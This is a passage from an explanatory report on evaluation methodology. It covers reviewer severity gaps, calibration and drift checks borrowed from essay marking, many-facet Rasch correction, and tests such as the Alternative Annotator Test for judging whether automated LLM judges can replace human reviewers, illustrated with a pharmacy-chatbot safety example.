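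Zhang and Esposito did not calculate the best interval for micro1 because they did not know the cost of a batch or of a mistake. They asked instead how long a result stays informative. Their benchmark was the change of 0.20 standard deviations around a software update in April, the largest around any update in the study. They estimated that the agent's quality moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week, apart from changes at the logged updates. The variance after the last batch was about 0.003, so the uncertainty reaches 0.20 after

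(0.20² − 0.003) / 0.086² ≈ 5 weeks

After five weeks without a new review, the company could therefore no longer tell whether a change as large as that one had happened.

This figure is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. Steady weekly movement also fits the data poorly, because most of the movement outside the logged updates came from one jump in late May. When the researchers allowed for that jump separately, their estimate of the remaining weekly movement fell to zero. The company's records did not explain the jump, but the researchers suggest a delayed effect of the April update, an unrecorded change or a different mix of candidates. Reviewer B had started in the batch just before the jump, so reviewer A may also have begun to apply the checklist differently around then.

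Five weeks is therefore a poor rule for other organisations, and perhaps even for micro1. A sensible schedule would include a review after every known update, plus regular reviews to catch unrecorded changes.

### Why severity gaps differ between settings

The 0.79 gap at micro1 is surprisingly large compared with HealthBench, where differences in physicians' severity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. The standard deviation of severity in HealthBench was therefore √0.024 ≈ 0.155 times the standard deviation of all verdicts. The difference between two randomly chosen physicians has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.22. The micro1 gap was between three and four times this typical difference.

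A third study found an even larger gap. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 AI answers about mental health. After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists scored eight qualities of each answer on a five-point scale. Their average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64.

| Study | Reviewers | Type of score | Gap in standard deviations |
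|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | 186 physicians | One yes-or-no verdict | 0.22, typical pair |
| Zhang and Esposito | Two main reviewers | Average of nine checklist scores | 0.79, the only main pair |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | 1.25, most lenient and strictest |

Panel size explains little of this. A pair of reviewers can be unusually far apart by chance, and the 1.25 is the largest of three gaps, so neither figure is a good estimate of a typical gap. But if severity among the HealthBench physicians follows a bell curve, fewer than one pair in a thousand would differ by as much as 0.79. Panel size does affect how much the average score shifts when a reviewer is replaced. If the new reviewer scores 0.79 lower, the average falls by 0.40 for a two-person team, but by only 0.004 for 186 people with equal workloads.

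The way each study builds its scores probably matters more. A single yes-or-no verdict is noisy, which makes any steady difference between reviewers look small by comparison. Averaging several verdicts reduces the noise but not a reviewer's steady strictness. If each physician's score in HealthBench were an average of nine verdicts, with equal strictness on all nine and unrelated noise, the typical gap would rise from 0.22 to about 0.60. Real verdicts on one answer are related, so the true figure would be lower, but averaging could still explain a good part of the difference.

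The gap between reviewers also depends on the criterion, most clearly at micro1. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on delays but only 0.13 below on conversation structure. The two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen, but not on how long a pause is too long, which is a matter of degree. B's overall impressions were slightly higher than A's, and B reported fewer critical failures (2.0% of recordings, against 5.0%). Calling B the strict reviewer in general would therefore be misleading, and correcting every criterion by 0.79 would make some scores worse.

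The psychiatrists differed most, by 1.69 points, on whether an answer was clear about the AI's limits. The strictest gave 92% of the answers a 2 because they expected the AI to say explicitly that it was not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The rubric evidently allowed both readings. Jafari and colleagues regard this as a real difference in clinical values, but an organisation could still settle it by choosing one rule and writing it down.

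HealthBench may contain similar gaps that the 2.4% figure does not capture, because that figure measures only whether a physician is strict across all criteria. A physician who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about tone would look average, and both tendencies would be part of the unexplained 81.8% in Borgohain and Mariathas' model.

The effect of the task itself is harder to estimate, because no study gave the same reviewers and the same kind of rubric to both tasks. Medical content alone doesn't determine the size of the gap, because doctors produced both the smallest and the largest figures in the table. The pharmacy chain therefore can't use a severity estimate from another study. It would have to measure the gap between its own reviewers, separately for each criterion, and again whenever someone joins or the rubric changes.

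## Calibration procedures and the statistical correction of reviewers

Examination bodies that mark essays face the same problem as the pharmacy chain. An essay, like a chatbot's answer, can be good in many ways, and its score should not depend on who marks it. These bodies try to bring markers to a common standard before and during marking, and some also correct the scores for any remaining differences between markers.

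### A calibration procedure step by step

The table adapts methods from two sources to the review of AI outputs. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) is a manual from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (2010) is a shorter account by McClellan, who directed human scoring research at ETS.

| Step | Fault it detects | Record it leaves |
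|---|---|---|
| Pilot on borderline items | Cases that the rubric does not settle | The pilot items and what made each one hard |
| Independent scoring before discussion | Differences that a discussion would hide | Each reviewer's first verdicts |
| Revision of the rubric | Rules that reviewers read in different ways | Dated versions, with a reason for each change |
| Entry test | Reviewers who cannot apply the rubric | Test items, scores and number of attempts |
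| Unmarked known-answer items | Carelessness or misunderstanding during the work | Each reviewer's accuracy by date and type of mistake |
| Anchor items at fixed intervals | A change in the reviewers' standard | Old and new verdicts on the same items |
| Overlap between reviewers | Differences in severity | Who judged what, with the paired verdicts |
| Adjudication | The mistake or gap behind each split | Original verdicts, the ruling, its author and the reason |
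| Retraining or removal | Problems that persist after feedback | The rule, the evidence and what happened to earlier verdicts |

The pilot needs borderline items because reviewers will agree on easy ones under almost any rubric. The pharmacy chain might pick 40 answers, including several to customers who don't mention whether they are pregnant. Reviewers should score them alone before discussing them, because if a senior pharmacist spoke first, the others might follow, and the chain wouldn't learn that the rubric had left them in doubt. The chain should then test the revised rubric on new answers, since reviewers will remember their scores for the old ones. ETS also suggests having markers think aloud as they score, which can reveal when someone reaches the right score for the wrong reason.

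Examination bodies repeat the entry test far more often than most reviews of AI outputs seem to. At ETS, McClellan writes, markers had to pass again at the start of every shift. Anyone who failed got more training and a second attempt, and anyone who failed twice could not mark during that shift. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study of markers of students' written answers, found that results in the qualifying stage predicted markers' later accuracy, while experience and education did not. This supports testing people on the rubric itself. The markers had presumably all met the employer's minimum requirements, so the study does not show that the chain could do without pharmacists.

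### Known-answer items during the work

Unlabeled known-answer items show whether reviewers who passed the entry test still apply the rubric during routine work. In one of ETS's examples, about every 20th essay was such an item for an experienced group that marked all year. In another, where marking took place once a year, every tenth essay was one.

The share of answers with known verdicts affects how quickly an organisation notices a problem with a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 answers a day, one in 20 of which has a known verdict, and the reviewer's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. Checking the reviewer against 20 known verdicts takes four days. If the organisation steps in after three or more mistakes in those 20, it has about a 79% chance of catching this reviewer, and it will wrongly flag about 8% of reviewers who are still at 95%. In those four days, the reviewer will also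 have judged 380 real answers. In live checking, customers will already have acted on some of them.

*How Do You Grade the Graders?*, by Khan, an engineer at the medical AI company Qure.ai, describes a small system for checking reviewers' work against trusted answers. The company hired three people to transcribe, translate and summarise calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 calls contains three that doctors or other trusted staff have already done. The software keeps a frozen copy of each trusted answer, so later corrections don't change past scores. It also stores the pass mark that applied on the day. Both records would help in a dispute, because the company could show which answer and pass mark it used.

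Khan prefers testing reviewers on items whose correct scores are hidden from them to measuring agreement, because agreement statistics miss mistakes that reviewers share. But McClellan notes that experts choose these items as clear examples of each score, which leaves out borderline cases. A random sample of work that two people score separately includes those cases, although it cannot show which of the two is right. The review process therefore needs both checks.

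The known answers can themselves be wrong. In one of ETS's examples, staff re-examined any known-answer essay on which fewer than 60% of markers gave the settled score, but they did not remove an essay for poor results alone. The chain shouldn't either, because an item like the paracetamol answer is one of the few that can reveal a mistake all its reviewers share, even though it may look defective when most of them fail it.

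### Anchor items and drift

An anchor item is one that reviewers have already judged and judge again without knowing it. In ETS's example, markers each year rescored 2,000 essays from the previous three years, mixed in with new ones. Staff grouped the old essays by original score and investigated any group whose new average differed from that score by more than 0.25 points.

This rule can raise false alarms. Some essays get a 5 out of 5 partly because the marker was generous, and a second marker will tend to score them lower. If the average score is 3 and two markers' scores correlate at 0.8, essays that first got a 5 will average about 4.6 the second time, and those that got a 1 will average about 1.4. Both groups would break the 0.25 limit even though no marker's standard had changed. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) examines how the design of such rescoring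 affects the results. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to rescore a random sample of old items and compare the two overall averages.

A verdict can also change because the correct answer has changed. McClellan's example is a science question about whether Pluto is a planet. Similarly, if official advice on a medicine changes in April, reviewers in June should judge some of January's answers differently, and those items can no longer serve as anchors in the chain.

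The number of anchors needed depends on the size of the shift to be detected. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 20 anchor essays to check for changes in severity in AI models that grade essays. The set detected four of the five changes that followed a change of model version, and detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays. Those models sometimes shifted by as much as 13% of the scale overnight. Human reviewers probably shift more gradually, so 20 anchors may well be too few for them.

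Drift among essay markers is common, but its effects can be small. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) reports that some markers became more or less accurate as the work went on, and others changed how they used parts of the scale. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the testing contractor Measurement Incorporated, summarises a study of one large school programme. Markers became stricter on some English tasks and more lenient on others, but the net effect on a student's result was less than one point, on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points. The contractor has an interest in that finding, but it is plausible because opposite shifts partly cancel in a student's total. Shifts cannot cancel in this way when an AI output gets one verdict from one reviewer.

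### Adjudication and removal

Besides a third vote or an expert's ruling, an organisation can settle a split by averaging the scores. In one of ETS's examples, a second person marked an essay if the first person and a computer differed by more than one point, and the student got the average of all three scores. The programme's past data suggested that averaging was more accurate than discarding the outlying score. Averaging makes sense for essay quality, where each score is a rough estimate of the same thing, but less sense when an answer may be dangerous. If a senior pharmacist explains why an answer could cause liver damage, two earlier "safe" verdicts should not count against that finding.

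Adjudicators usually see only the answers on which reviewers disagreed, so they miss the mistakes that reviewers share. The chain could add a random sample of the answers on which its reviewers agreed, but a small sample is weak evidence that the rest are correct. If the senior pharmacist rechecked 30 of the 174 answers that both shop assistants passed in January and found nothing wrong, the 174 could still include about 15 dangerous answers.

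McClellan writes that when a marker's problems persist, ETS can cancel all of that person's scores and have others mark the essays again. An organisation should decide in advance what triggers this, and should preferably base the trigger on items with known answers, because one based on disagreement with colleagues can flag the best reviewer. Retraining works better if reviewers see their own mistakes. Khan explains that at Qure.ai, the person who checks a transcript returns it with comments instead of quietly fixing it.

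### How much training achieves

Training does not make reviewers interchangeable, at least in the best-documented example. Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) examines 18 trained and monitored specialists who marked 307 essays in a test of German as a foreign language. Two specialists marked each essay on a four-level scale, and, depending on the pair, they gave the same level to between 10% and 70% of their shared essays. After adjustment for the essays each specialist received, the strictest marker's average was 1.23 levels below the most lenient one's.

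Nobody measured these markers before training, so they may have been even further apart. But the Council of Europe chapter cites several other studies in which large differences remained after extensive training, and others in which individual feedback had only a limited effect. The three psychiatrists who differed so widely had also attended a calibration session. By contrast, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found small differences in severity among the large, experienced groups that testing companies employ. Those companies also test their markers constantly and drop the weak ones, so training may explain only part of this. A company that hires a few people for a month and trains them for an afternoon should expect differences closer to the German result.

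How long any improvement lasts seems poorly documented. ETS advises retraining after long breaks but lets each programme decide what counts as a long break, and asks it to collect evidence on how often markers need to requalify. Testing markers at every shift suggests that ETS's staff did not trust the improvement to last, although they may simply have been cautious.

### The many-facet Rasch model

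If differences between reviewers remain, an organisation can either have two people score everything and resolve every disagreement, or adjust the scores statistically. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* describes both options. The usual tool for statistical adjustment is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A "facet" is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the reviewer or the criterion. Myford and Wolfe's *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* explains how to use the model to study markers.

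The model predicts how likely an output is to get a score of *k* rather than the score just below it:

ln(*P*ₙᵢⱼₖ / *P*ₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

- *P*ₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that reviewer *j* gives output *n* a score of *k* on criterion *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- θₙ is the quality of the output.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion. It is high if few outputs do well on it.
- αⱼ is the severity of the reviewer.
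- τₖ is the difficulty of the step from *k* − 1 to *k*. Reviewers may give a 4 readily, for instance, but a 5 only rarely.

The terms on the right are all in logits, so one extra logit of severity has the same effect on a score as one logit less quality. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together.

Suppose the pharmacy chain compares an old chatbot with a new one. Reviewer A, who is lenient, judged most of the old chatbot's answers, and reviewer B, who is strict, judged most of the new one's. The table shows how many answers each reviewer marked safe.

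| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Reviewer B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Raw total | 72 of 100 (72%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Adjusted for severity | 62% | 79% |

The old chatbot has the better raw totals, yet each reviewer passed a larger share of the new one's answers. To keep the calculation short, we can assign each chatbot a single quality θ. There is one criterion and one step, from "unsafe" to "safe", so δ and τ can both be set to zero.

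For the old chatbot, A's odds of saying "safe" are 64/16 = 4 and B's are 8/12 = 0.67. For the new one, they are 18/2 = 9 and 48/32 = 1.5. A's odds are six times B's in both cases, so the reviewers differ in severity by ln 6 = 1.79 logits. If severity is measured from the midpoint between them, A's is −0.90 and B's is +0.90. Rearranging the equation gives θ = ln(odds) + α. A's verdicts give a quality of 1.39 − 0.90 = 0.49 for the old chatbot and 2.20 − 0.90 = 1.30 for the new one, and B's verdicts give the same values. A reviewer of average severity would therefore pass 62% of the old chatbot's answers and 79% of the new one's.

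The new chatbot comes out ahead by 0.81 logits, but with so few answers the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 1.65, so the corrected order is likely but not certain. The chain could have avoided the problem without a statistical model by having each reviewer judge 50 answers from each chatbot. The raw totals would then have been 60% and 75%, in the right order. The model is more useful when there are many reviewers and criteria and an even split is impractical. It still needs some overlap between reviewers, as the correction at micro1 did.

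Raw averages can also hide differences between reviewers. Two of the 18 German markers looked equally strict, with averages of 3.45 and 3.48, but one had received better essays. After adjustment, their averages were 3.15 and 3.94.

### What the correction leaves out

The model measures each reviewer against the panel, not against the truth. In the example, zero severity is the midpoint between A and B. If B is stricter because only B knows which medicines interact, the true shares of safe answers are closer to B's 40% and 60% than to 62% and 79%. The correction would still rank the chatbots correctly, but the chain could not advertise the adjusted percentages. Known-answer items would help show which reviewer was more accurate.

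Correction also leaves most case-by-case disagreement in place. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. Even after allowing for reviewer severity, criterion and summary quality, the model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of about 0.9 points. Statistical correction comes too late for a customer who has already received a dangerous answer that a lenient reviewer approved.

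The measurement researcher George Engelhard advises caution about routinely adjusting scores for marker severity. He recommends looking closely at the individual scores of any marker who seems unusual.

### Correcting human labels in an AI evaluation

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings OpenAI published with a 2020 study of automatic summaries. (Jodi Casabianca also co-led the ETS manual.) Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across the criteria.

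The researchers used a version of the model in which each rater has their own values of τ, so they could see who avoids the ends of the scale as well as who is strict. Three raters were fairly severe for most sources and three were lenient. One of the severe raters, R10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the correction, two smaller models that OpenAI had trained on people's preferences moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking misrepresented the systems, and point out that severe raters, including R10, had scored one of the two models that rose.

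The example shows what the method can do, but there are good reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Severity alone should therefore not have changed the order much. The researchers also had to fit a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a combined one, and each fit has its own zero point. If one source had stricter raters, they would count as average in that source's fit, and the paper doesn't explain how the results were put on a common scale. It also doesn't test whether the changes in rank could be due to chance.

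Sunkavalli ranked AI essay graders by their agreement with human scores, before and after correcting for severity. The correction reversed the order of some graders, but none of the reversals was larger than chance could produce. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general concern about this family of models, which is that data from AI evaluations often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

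They suggest finding weak raters by flagging anyone in the top or bottom 2.5% for severity or for use of the scale. This rule flags the same share of people however good the panel is, and it is meaningless for a panel of three. A fixed standard, such as a minimum accuracy on known-answer items, avoids these problems.

### When calibration teaches a shared mistake

Calibration can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose two reviewers each judge 70% of borderline answers correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree 58% of the time. In a calibration session, they decide to call an answer safe if it tells the customer to consult a pharmacist. If that rule gives the right verdict for 70% of the answers, the reviewers will now agree every time but be wrong as often as before. They will also be wrong about the same answers, so the second reviewer will no longer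 catch the first one's mistakes.

This problem is well known in research on essay marking. The Council of Europe chapter calls it the agreement–accuracy paradox and warns that markers may reach high agreement by attending to superficial features. Agreement can be high even when the rating scale does not work as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments. Alpha was 0.758 for an item about violence, yet the statistical model showed that the item's five answer options did not work as an ordered scale.

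The objection is weaker when the organisation only needs a convention. No fact determines how blunt a reply can be before it is impolite, so reviewers who follow a written company rule are not making a mistake. The objection is serious for questions about harm, where a rule can be wrong even if it is clear and popular.

One response is to leave reviewers' standards alone and correct for them statistically afterwards. The many-facet model suits this approach because it treats each rater as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine", as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* puts it. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) concludes that a strict and a lenient reviewer ought to give the same comment different scores, provided that each is consistent. This works for comparing two chatbots, but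 in live checking a customer's treatment would depend on which reviewer was on duty, so a common standard is worth the risk of conformity there.

An organisation that calibrates its reviewers can check what they have learned. The most direct test uses items that are never discussed in calibration sessions and whose verdicts come from outside the training team, for example from published drug-interaction data. Reviewers judge some of these items before calibration and a comparable set afterwards. If they then agree with one another more often but match the outside verdicts no more often, they have learned a convention. Some items should test for likely shortcuts, such as approving any answer that recommends seeing a pharmacist. An answer that makes this recommendation but also gives a dangerous dose would do this.

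In a second test, the chain gives the written rubric to qualified people who attended none of the sessions and compares their verdicts with the calibrated panel's. If the verdicts differ widely, part of the panel's standard is missing from the rubric. Close agreement is less informative, because the rubric itself may be wrong.

A third clue comes from the Rasch model, which predicts how much a reviewer's scores should vary around their expected values. The *infit* statistic compares the actual variation with this prediction and has an expected value of 1. A value well below 1 (common limits are 0.5 and 0.7) means the scores are suspiciously regular. The Council of Europe chapter suggests that paired markers may be consulting each other, or that one may be imitating the other to avoid a penalty for disagreeing. But a reviewer who gives nearly everything a middling score can also produce a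 low value, so it is a reason to examine the verdicts but doesn't prove copying.

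## Experiments that compare human reviewers with automated judges

Having people review every chatbot answer is slow and expensive, so many organisations use an automated judge, usually after checking on a sample that its verdicts match those of human reviewers. This carries over any faults in the human review to the automated one. If the pharmacy chain picked the judge that best matched its two shop assistants, that judge would probably approve the paracetamol answer and keep approving similar answers for as long as the chain used it.

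### The Alternative Annotator Test

A judge's match with people is hard to interpret on its own, because people also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual reviewers. An organisation may use the judge in place of people if it represents the panel about as well as a member of the panel does. The test has six steps:

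1. At least three reviewers and the automated judge each give verdicts on 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The organisation leaves out one reviewer. For each item, it counts how many of the remaining reviewers the judge matches, and how many the left-out reviewer matches.
3. It calculates how often the judge does at least as well as the left-out reviewer, and how often the reviewer does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
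4. It subtracts an allowance from the reviewer's rate because the judge is cheaper. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled reviewers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. It tests whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the reduced rate. If so, the judge beats that reviewer.
6. It repeats this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of reviewers whom the judge beats, and the judge passes at 0.5 or more.

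Suppose pharmacists A, B and C and a judge each mark 100 answers safe or unsafe. With three reviewers and yes-or-no verdicts, an answer affects the comparison only if one of the four disagrees with all the others. If the judge is the one that disagrees, every pharmacist does better than the judge on that answer. If A is the one that disagrees, the judge does better than A. All other answers are ties.

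If the judge is alone in its verdict on 8 answers, pharmacist A on 6, B on 3 and C on 12, then the judge does at least as well as each pharmacist on 92 answers.

| Pharmacist left out | Judge's rate | Pharmacist's rate | Pharmacist's rate after the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 94% | 74% |
| B | 92% | 97% | 77% |
| C | 92% | 88% | 68% |

The judge is 18 points above A's reduced rate, with a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also beats B and C, for a winning rate of 1. Without the allowance it would beat none of them, because it trails A and B, and its 4-point lead over C could easily be due to chance.

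The choice of allowance often decides the result. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of values on four models, which failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most and their labels are the most reliable. This seems the wrong way round for the pharmacy chain, since it allows the judge to fall furthest behind people on the questions where a mistake could injure someone. The researchers accept any value that an organisation can justify, and the justification can include the consequences of mistakes.

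### A judge that never finds anything

The allowance makes the test especially easy to pass when failures are rare. Suppose all three pharmacists flag the same 6 answers out of 100, and the judge marks everything safe. The judge disagrees with the pharmacists on those 6 answers, and the pharmacists never disagree with each other, so the rates are 94% for the judge and 100% for each pharmacist. The expert allowance reduces the 100% to 80%, so the judge beats all three pharmacists without finding any unsafe answers. It would also pass with an allowance of 0.15, but not with 0.1.

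A similar result appeared in SummEval, a real dataset of machine-written summaries, where 89% of the human scores for consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral-v3, a small model, also gave mostly 5s and passed the test on that criterion. Other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and did much worse. Yet across the whole dataset, Mistral-v3's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores.

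Calderon and colleagues consider Mistral's result a real match with how the reviewers used the scale, but they also offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. An organisation looking for rare dangerous answers needs that version and should also report the share of unsafe answers the judge caught.

### Results on ten datasets, and a newer test

The original experiments used six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight datasets. Adding four worked examples to the instructions raised the total to nine. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared conversations with two chatbots.

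Those models are now far out of date, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current judges. The differences between criteria will probably last longer. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features but had difficulty with shape features such as asymmetry. On emotional support for queer young people, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on four of the other nine qualities. An organisation should therefore test a judge separately on each criterion.

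The same three researchers helped write a successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), designed for projects in which different people judge different items, as is common in crowd work. The test takes three human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares the panel's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The judge passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

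This test would reject the judge that marks everything safe. The three pharmacists agreed perfectly, so their alpha was 1.00, and replacing one of their verdicts on each answer with the judge's would reduce it to 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used whichever prompt worked best. The 47% is probably slightly too high, because trying up to five prompts on the same data gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Every model passed on restaurant review sentiment, but none passed on four other datasets, including ones on persuasion and hate speech.

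For one dataset of small photographs, the researchers could also check the verdicts against independent labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right (their average accuracy here was 94%), but it doesn't cover cases where most of the panel is wrong.

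### Shared mistakes and unreliable panels

Suppose three shop assistants review 100 answers, and all pass three answers that resemble the paracetamol answer. A judge that also passes those answers ties with the assistants on them, while a judge that correctly fails them as dangerous scores lower because it disagrees with the assistants. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test is one that always gives the panel's majority verdict or, for numerical scores, its average. Knowledge that the panel lacks can therefore never raise a judge's score. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with people.

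An unreliable panel causes a different problem, because a poor judge can pass the test when the reviewers rarely agree with one another. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that chose labels at random never passed when the panel's alpha was above 0.1, but it sometimes passed when alpha was lower. They recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. That is still far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, so a pass at that level may only mean that the judge is as unreliable as the person it would replace. An organisation could also hire weak reviewers on purpose to make its judge look good, which is one reason Calderon and colleagues want every report to include the agreement between the human reviewers.

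A model can also pass overall while matching some of the raters poorly. In one dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

A variant of the original test reduces the problem of shared mistakes by having one trusted expert label the sample, then comparing how well the judge and the ordinary reviewers match that expert. The pharmacy chain could have its senior pharmacist label 100 answers, so that a judge would get credit for spotting the paracetamol problem. The chain should also report how the shop assistants scored, since beating very weak reviewers proves little about the judge's quality. Whichever version it uses, people must give their verdicts before they see the judge's, because less expert reviewers in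 particular tend to defer to it.

### Predicting experts' preferences between research proposals

Panels are least reliable on questions that experts find hard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher will prefer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four people scored each proposal from 1 to 5.

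Working alone, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% from guessing. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Based on the transcripts, 17% of the disagreements came from someone misreading the proposal, 23% from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

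Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for the final test. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher, who was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Researchers from outside that discussion matched these answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing. The other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

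The 77% figure is rough because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. In those cases, the calculation compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Some of the models' mistakes came from applying the rubric badly. The rubric told reviewers not to focus on how well each proposal answered its particular question, but the models often did so even though they had the same rubric. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so anyone who uses an automated judge to compare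 two outputs should run it in both orders.

The study is strong evidence that these models could not stand in for this group of researchers. It is weaker evidence about whether the models can recognise good research, because their answers were marked against researchers' preferences rather than the projects' results. A model would lose a point for picking the project that would have taught the field more if a confident researcher preferred the other one.

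### AI peer reviews and who judged them

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found the opposite on a related task. They collected 134 human reviews of 124 academic papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a specially written prompt and web access.

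The AI reviews were better on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made most of these judgements. It first identified the topics a review should cover from the paper alone, then compared the two reviews on those topics with their authorship hidden. Using a judge from a different company prevents a model from favouring its own writing, but AI models may also favour one another's style, or give too much credit to fluent comments that would fit any paper. To test whether style affected the judgements, King and Worthington had the human reviews reworded to sound like the AI's. They also checked each review's claims against the paper to catch fluent but poorly grounded comments.

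Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs blind, and they too preferred the AI reviews. This is the most persuasive evidence because it does not depend on an AI model's judgment. Scoring by topic may still favour a review that covers everything over one that concentrates on a single serious flaw, although rapidPeer asked its reviewers to be comprehensive. The study did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

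King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer. This affiliation is unlikely to explain the finding that a machine writes better reviews, since any resulting bias would probably favor the human ones.

Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal in which two editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI-written ones higher on five of seven criteria. In a Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) evaluation, expert scientists judged each point in the reviews separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. Opus 4.8 may have done better because it is a newer model, but the studies also used different judges and human reviews.

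These results are compatible with *TASTE*. A model can write a thorough critique of a paper and still be poor at guessing which project a researcher would support. For the pharmacy chain, a judge's skill at explaining drug interactions is not enough evidence that it will separate "safe" from "unsafe" where a pharmacist would.

### The case for and against human labels as the standard

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* argues that human labels should not automatically take precedence over AI labels. Three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 AI models classified texts from 14 political science studies, using the same instructions. Apart from one older model, the AI models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the students considerably less often. The models disagreed most, with people and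 with one another, on the texts that the students disagreed about. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

If a text has two reasonable readings, it makes little sense to call the model's reading an error just because one student chose the other. The paper therefore suggests sending human reviewers the texts on which several models disagree, since these are likely to be ambiguous. This would save the pharmacy chain a lot of work, but it would miss mistakes that the models share, which were common in the test of Colombian law.

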